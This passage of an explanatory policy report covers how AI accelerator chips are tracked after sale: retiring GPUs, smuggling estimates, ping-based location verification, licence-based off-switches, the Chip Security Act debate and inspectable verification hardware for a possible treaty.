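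A board that won't switch on is harder to deal with, because nobody can run the erase command or confirm that it worked. The maker may want the board back under warranty, while the security team wants to shred it. Judging by the repair prices in Shenzhen, an H100 was worth roughly $14,000 to $28,000 new, so shredding every failed card soon becomes expensive. Removing and destroying only the storage chips preserves some of the card's value but may void the warranty.

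Erasing data doesn't erase the device key. On a chip such as AMD's Milan, the secret is stored in fuses that nobody can reset. Some chips are designed so they can be retired. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, has a permanent "scrap" state that disables it. Sellers rarely want this, since a GPU that can no longer attest is worth less to an honest buyer.

A resold GPU still has a valid identity. In a sample attestation result that Intel publishes, the GPU's certificate runs until the end of the year 9999, while the certificates for its reference measurements expire in 2027. The expiry of the measurement certificates may eventually stop old firmware from passing attestation, but it won't retire the chip. Revoking the GPU's certificate would, but it would also harm a buyer who has done nothing wrong.

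Verifiers that rely on an operator's list of approved devices will reject a retired GPU if the operator removes its identity from the list before the machine leaves the building. If the operator waits for the recycler's receipt, verifiers may accept the old server for weeks while it sits in a warehouse.

Nvidia might sometimes notice when a scrapped GPU comes back into use. Under the terms of its free attestation service, Nvidia collects the device's certificates and the internet address they came from. But it collects this data for security and troubleshooting and deletes it when it is no longer needed, so an operator can't rely on Nvidia to track GPUs after they are sold.

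## Chips that report their location or need a licence to run

A government that restricts where GPUs may go needs to track them after the sale, and it can't assume the owner will help. The owner also controls the locks, seals and lists of known machines, so the safeguard can't rely on those protections.

### How restricted chips reach China

In *Covert Compute*, an analysis for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, Kondi (2026) traces restricted AI chips that reached China through university purchases and Southeast Asian ports. Smugglers often set up a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, import the chips legally, relabel them and send them on. The company then disappears. A researcher told Transformer, for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to about 10,000.

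Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled vary widely. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a CNAS estimate of 100,000 chips in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a later estimate of more than 450,000 over 2024 and 2025. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and called smuggling "a nonfactor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

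Court cases cover only detected smuggling. If they accounted for 50,000 chips, the true total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggling undetected and 500,000 with 90 percent undetected. Feldgoise also notes that the estimates depend heavily on the undetected share, which nobody can observe.

The security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs at internet addresses in China through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to anyone. Lava warned that this doesn't prove where the GPUs are, since a proxy can route traffic through China from somewhere else. A proxy can also make a GPU in China appear to be elsewhere, so a regulator can't rely on internet addresses to locate GPUs.

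### Timing a signed reply

Location verification means checking from outside where a chip physically is. Satellite navigation is a poor choice for data centres because walls often block the signals and an owner can fake them. The leading alternative is ping-based verification, which relies on the speed of light.

When the maker exports a chip, it records the chip's identity, its public key and the place where the buyer will install it. Later, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates the greatest distance the chip could be from it:

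$$d_{\max} = \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the signal speed, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume 1,500 kilometres.

If a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, a reply within 10 milliseconds to a landmark in the city rules out China on either assumption, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 1,900 kilometres away. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply in under about 0.9 milliseconds for the cautious regulator to rule out China. Landmarks therefore have to be much closer to the chips.

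Even without tampering, a chip usually looks farther away than it is. If a chip is 500 kilometres from the landmark, the cable route is 50% longer than the straight line, and network equipment adds 2 milliseconds, the reply takes 9.5 milliseconds and the limit is 950 kilometres. The chip also needs to sign the timed reply much faster than the OpenPcc prototype produces an attestation, because a two-second delay would give a limit of 200,000 kilometres, five times the distance around the Earth.

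A chip's owner can delay its reply to a landmark but can't make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. As long as the chip's key is safe, delay can only make the chip look farther away, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur. A delayed reply would also leave a suspiciously large area in which the chip could be. An advocate of the method told AI Frontiers that the landmark gets no information about the data the chip is processing.

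Location checks depend on the chip's key staying secret, because someone who extracted it could answer for the chip from another place. Nvidia's key is inside the GPU's silicon, so extracting it would require highly specialised tools, though a state might have them. One stolen key does less damage here than in confidential computing, because a regulator with a registry expects one answer from each chip. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would therefore have to extract 10,000 keys. A design flaw like the one in AMD's Milan processors could make extracting them much easier.

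Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. It isn't yet clear whether the method could distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, or recognise the same chip after years of wear.

Even a secure ping is accurate only to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. It also can't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese firm rented GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, the chips would pass every location check, so the US Commerce Department issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

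Smugglers are unlikely to let their chips respond, so the regulator will mostly be looking for chips that have stopped responding. Chips also stop responding because they break or sit in a warehouse. Suppose that out of a million exported chips, 50,000 stop responding for innocent reasons in a year and smugglers divert 20,000. Only 29 percent of the unresponsive chips would then be smuggled. But if a thousand chips from one new customer stopped responding in the same week, that would be a much stronger lead than a thousand scattered failures, and investigators could start with such clusters.

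### Inspections against pings

In CSET's 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen assessed whether methods of locating chips were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They compared physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory management tools, satellite positioning, pings, and topology methods, which infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

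The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is fairly strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular choice of numbers, but weaker evidence about anything the model leaves out, because all the scenarios come from the same model. For example, a cheap way to extract keys could reduce the value of pings without making inspections worse.

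CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, initially accept any method that meets the four criteria. CSET considers inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up leads. Unlike another ping, an inspection can reveal why a chip has stopped responding.

It is unclear how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would fare under these criteria. It works on the H100's generation and the two after it, but supports attestation only on the newer two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a GPU's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. Nvidia hasn't said how audits will establish location.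 If the audits rely on what the customer's machine reports, the tool would have much the same weakness as the inventory tools that CSET rejected.

### What pings would cost

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer credits IAPS with an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The first estimate may be lower because it assumes rented or existing servers. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers.

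Both amounts are small compared with the price of the chips. Spread over a million GPUs, the larger is $2.50 to $12.50 per GPU per year. But both estimates come from the same institute, so their rough agreement that the cost is low isn't independent confirmation.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* cites a 2020 analysis by the chip maker Infineon in which tracking raised the cost of a $2 microcontroller to $5. An extra $3 would be trivial on an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but it may not be enough to make a secure system for one.

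The server estimates leave out the people who maintain the registry and investigate silent chips. Spending one hour on each of the 70,000 silent chips in the earlier example would occupy about 40 people for a year. AI Frontiers describes BIS as badly underfunded, so a shortage of staff may limit the system more than server capacity does.

### Licences and off-switches

A location check gives investigators a lead but doesn't stop the chip from working. Some proposals would also require a licence for the chip to run. An issuer, such as the maker or an agency, signs a message that allows a specific chip to run for a limited time or do a limited amount of computation. The chip checks the signature with a public key in its permanent memory, and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out. It needs a counter that the owner can't reset, or the owner could reuse the licence.

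A different design lets the chip run until it receives a signed command to stop. Both are off-switches, but they fail in different ways.

| Event | Licence that runs out | Command to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer's service goes down | Chips stop once their licences run out | Chips keep running |
| The owner disconnects the chip | It stops once its licence runs out | It never receives the command |
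| Someone steals the issuing key | The thief can license smuggled chips | The thief can stop any chip they can reach |
| A government orders the issuer to cut off a country | Chips there stop at different times | Chips that are online stop at once |

A remote shutdown command is almost useless against a smuggler, who can disconnect the chip so that the command never arrives and the chip keeps running. A chip that needs a licence stops working if the licence can't be renewed, so a fault in the licensing system can shut down chips that belong to honest owners.

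The length of the licence determines how large that cost is. Suppose that every chip requests a new licence when half of its current one is left:

| Licence length | Longest issuer outage that stops no chip | Longest time a smuggled chip runs after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 1 week |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year |

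A smuggled accelerator may be useful for years, so a government loses little by letting it run for another 30 days. A 30-day licence would also have outlasted the week in 2025 when Fortanix couldn't supply key attestations, whereas with a one-day licence every customer's chips would have stopped.

Isolated licence failures would add few interruptions to a large training job. If one renewal in 100,000 failed, a job on 100,000 GPUs with monthly licences would suffer about one extra interruption a month, while broken hardware at the rates Meta and Lablup recorded would cause roughly 900 to 2,400. The greater danger is that many licences fail together because the issuer lets a certificate expire or corrupts its database. Chips that need a licence are designed to stop without one, whereas PCs kept starting in 2026 after Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates expired. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour,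 stopping 100,000 of them would cost $4.8 million a day.

Someone who stole an issuing key could license smuggled chips until the makers had updated every chip to reject it. A chip with only one issuer key in permanent memory can't switch to another, so designers would have to include spare keys from the start. Owners may also attack the check itself, as counterfeiters did with the licence checks on Cisco's network equipment.

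Another proposal, geofencing, would combine the two mechanisms to disable chips found in the wrong place. This would make false alarms much more harmful. If one check in 10,000 wrongly fails and a regulator checks 100,000 chips daily, there are ten false alarms a day. An investigator can follow up ten doubtful leads, but geofencing could shut down a hospital's GPU because a damaged cable forced its traffic onto a longer route.

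### The H20 dispute

Buyers also want to know who else could use an off-switch. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export limits. Readers of Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quoted the accusation that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. The quoted passage didn't mention any test of an H20. One reader asked how a GPU would receive the shutdown command, since it doesn't handle the computer's network connection.

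Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and argued that both were bad ideas for GPUs. Transformer points out that checking a chip's location by timing its replies requires neither, but suggests that Nvidia has the same commercial concern about location checks, that foreign customers would lose trust.

Firmware that only signs a random number can't stop the chip, but that may not reassure a buyer. Nvidia signs the GPU's firmware, so it could in principle send out an update that does more, and the buyer can't read the design to check. A buyer who refuses updates for this reason also misses their security fixes.

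### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. The act would require makers to secure exported advanced chips with a mechanism that helps show whether someone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, under which the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require it, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version. Makers would also have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be.

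Rehman objects that periodic inspections give owners time to prepare, and wants some of them to be unannounced. An owner who had smuggled chips away would have to show inspectors chips it no longer had. It might borrow others to replace them, but an inspector who checked each chip's signed identity instead of counting boxes would notice the substitutes. Surprise therefore matters less if inspectors check identities.

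Supporters argue that the Act is flexible and limited. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* stresses that companies could choose the method that suits them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The fund rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government proposed in the 1990s that would have let the authorities read messages. It also says the Act forbids kill switches, but the bill text it quotes says only that the Act doesn't require them. IAPS argues that reliable checks could reduce the need to ban sales to whole countries.

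The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. "Untested" is fair if it means not tested at scale against owners who want to cheat, since the H100 demonstration didn't do that. "Infeasible" is harder to defend. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

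Nvidia then partly settled the matter itself at the end of November, when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud providers. It will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The requirement is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 position, because the tool reads data and doesn't shut anything down. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chips and no penalty for refusing. The requirement also seems not to cover chips that smugglers buy through a shell company that isn't a cloud provider.

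Critics also worry that foreign buyers will turn to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. The article also says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

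The satellite case is a good warning because those buyers could get comparable parts elsewhere. The Huawei figure is much weaker evidence because it covers sales within China, where US rules already kept out Nvidia's best chips. It doesn't show whether a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf would reject a chip because it answers location pings, and nobody seems to have measured that. A buyer avoiding American tracking would have to accept a Chinese supplier that might raise similar concerns.

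The policy around the Act is also inconsistent, since tracking chips is much less useful if the government licenses the same chips for sale to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, almost twice the number estimated to have been smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the main model involved.

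As of early December 2026, the Act looks likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill. People familiar with the talks told Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*) that on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it and two other chip bills. They expected the final text within days. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

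According to Eastland, the Act would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department could apparently choose a method that CSET considers insecure. If the March deadlines remain unchanged and the president signs the Act in December 2026, exporters may not need any mechanism until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until about the end of 2030.

### Verification hardware outside the chip

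A treaty limiting AI training would test these mechanisms more than export controls do. Each government would have to trust reports from chips that the other side owns and that one of the two sides probably designed. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that it wouldn't accept an American chip as a neutral source of evidence.

The alternative is separate verification hardware, such as a sealed device attached to a data centre's network that records how much data moves between servers, or a limiter that stops large groups of GPUs working together. Both governments could build or inspect this hardware.

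| | Mechanism on the chip | Separate verification hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to be trusted | The chip maker | Whoever builds, seals and installs the device |
| Existing chips | Firmware may add pings, but not new circuits | Works with chips already in use |
| Coverage | Every new chip, wherever it goes | Only sites that admit inspectors |
| Inspection | Very hard, because the circuits are tiny and the design is secret | Easier, if the device is simple |
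| Failure | May stop the chip | May interrupt the cluster or leave a gap in the record |

The strongest argument for separate hardware is that it is easier to inspect. Imaging detected altered cells well in chips with features of 40 nanometres or larger. That technology is far too old for a competitive accelerator but adequate for a recording device. Each government could choose devices at random, cut them open and compare them with a design that both hold. If one device in ten had been altered, cutting open 29 from a large batch would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered device.

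Separate hardware also avoids some of the timing problem. Major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, and older chips remain in use afterwards. A government could install a network device in an existing data centre much sooner, but it would first have to agree on the design with its rival, and reaching agreement might take longer than the engineering.

Separate monitoring hardware covers only the data centres that a country declares, so it can't find hidden ones. A registry of chips with regular pings would help more with that, because chips missing from every declared site would prompt a search. The separate hardware also needs guards or tamper-responding enclosures, since it spends years in a building that the other side controls.

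Maintenance gives both sides opportunities to cheat or to accuse each other. If 1,000 recording devices each fail once in ten years, about two break every week. A government that treats every gap in the record as a violation would soon make false accusations, while one that accepts every explanation gives the other side a way to hide a training run. A second recorder on each link, with its own power supply, would reduce the gaps.
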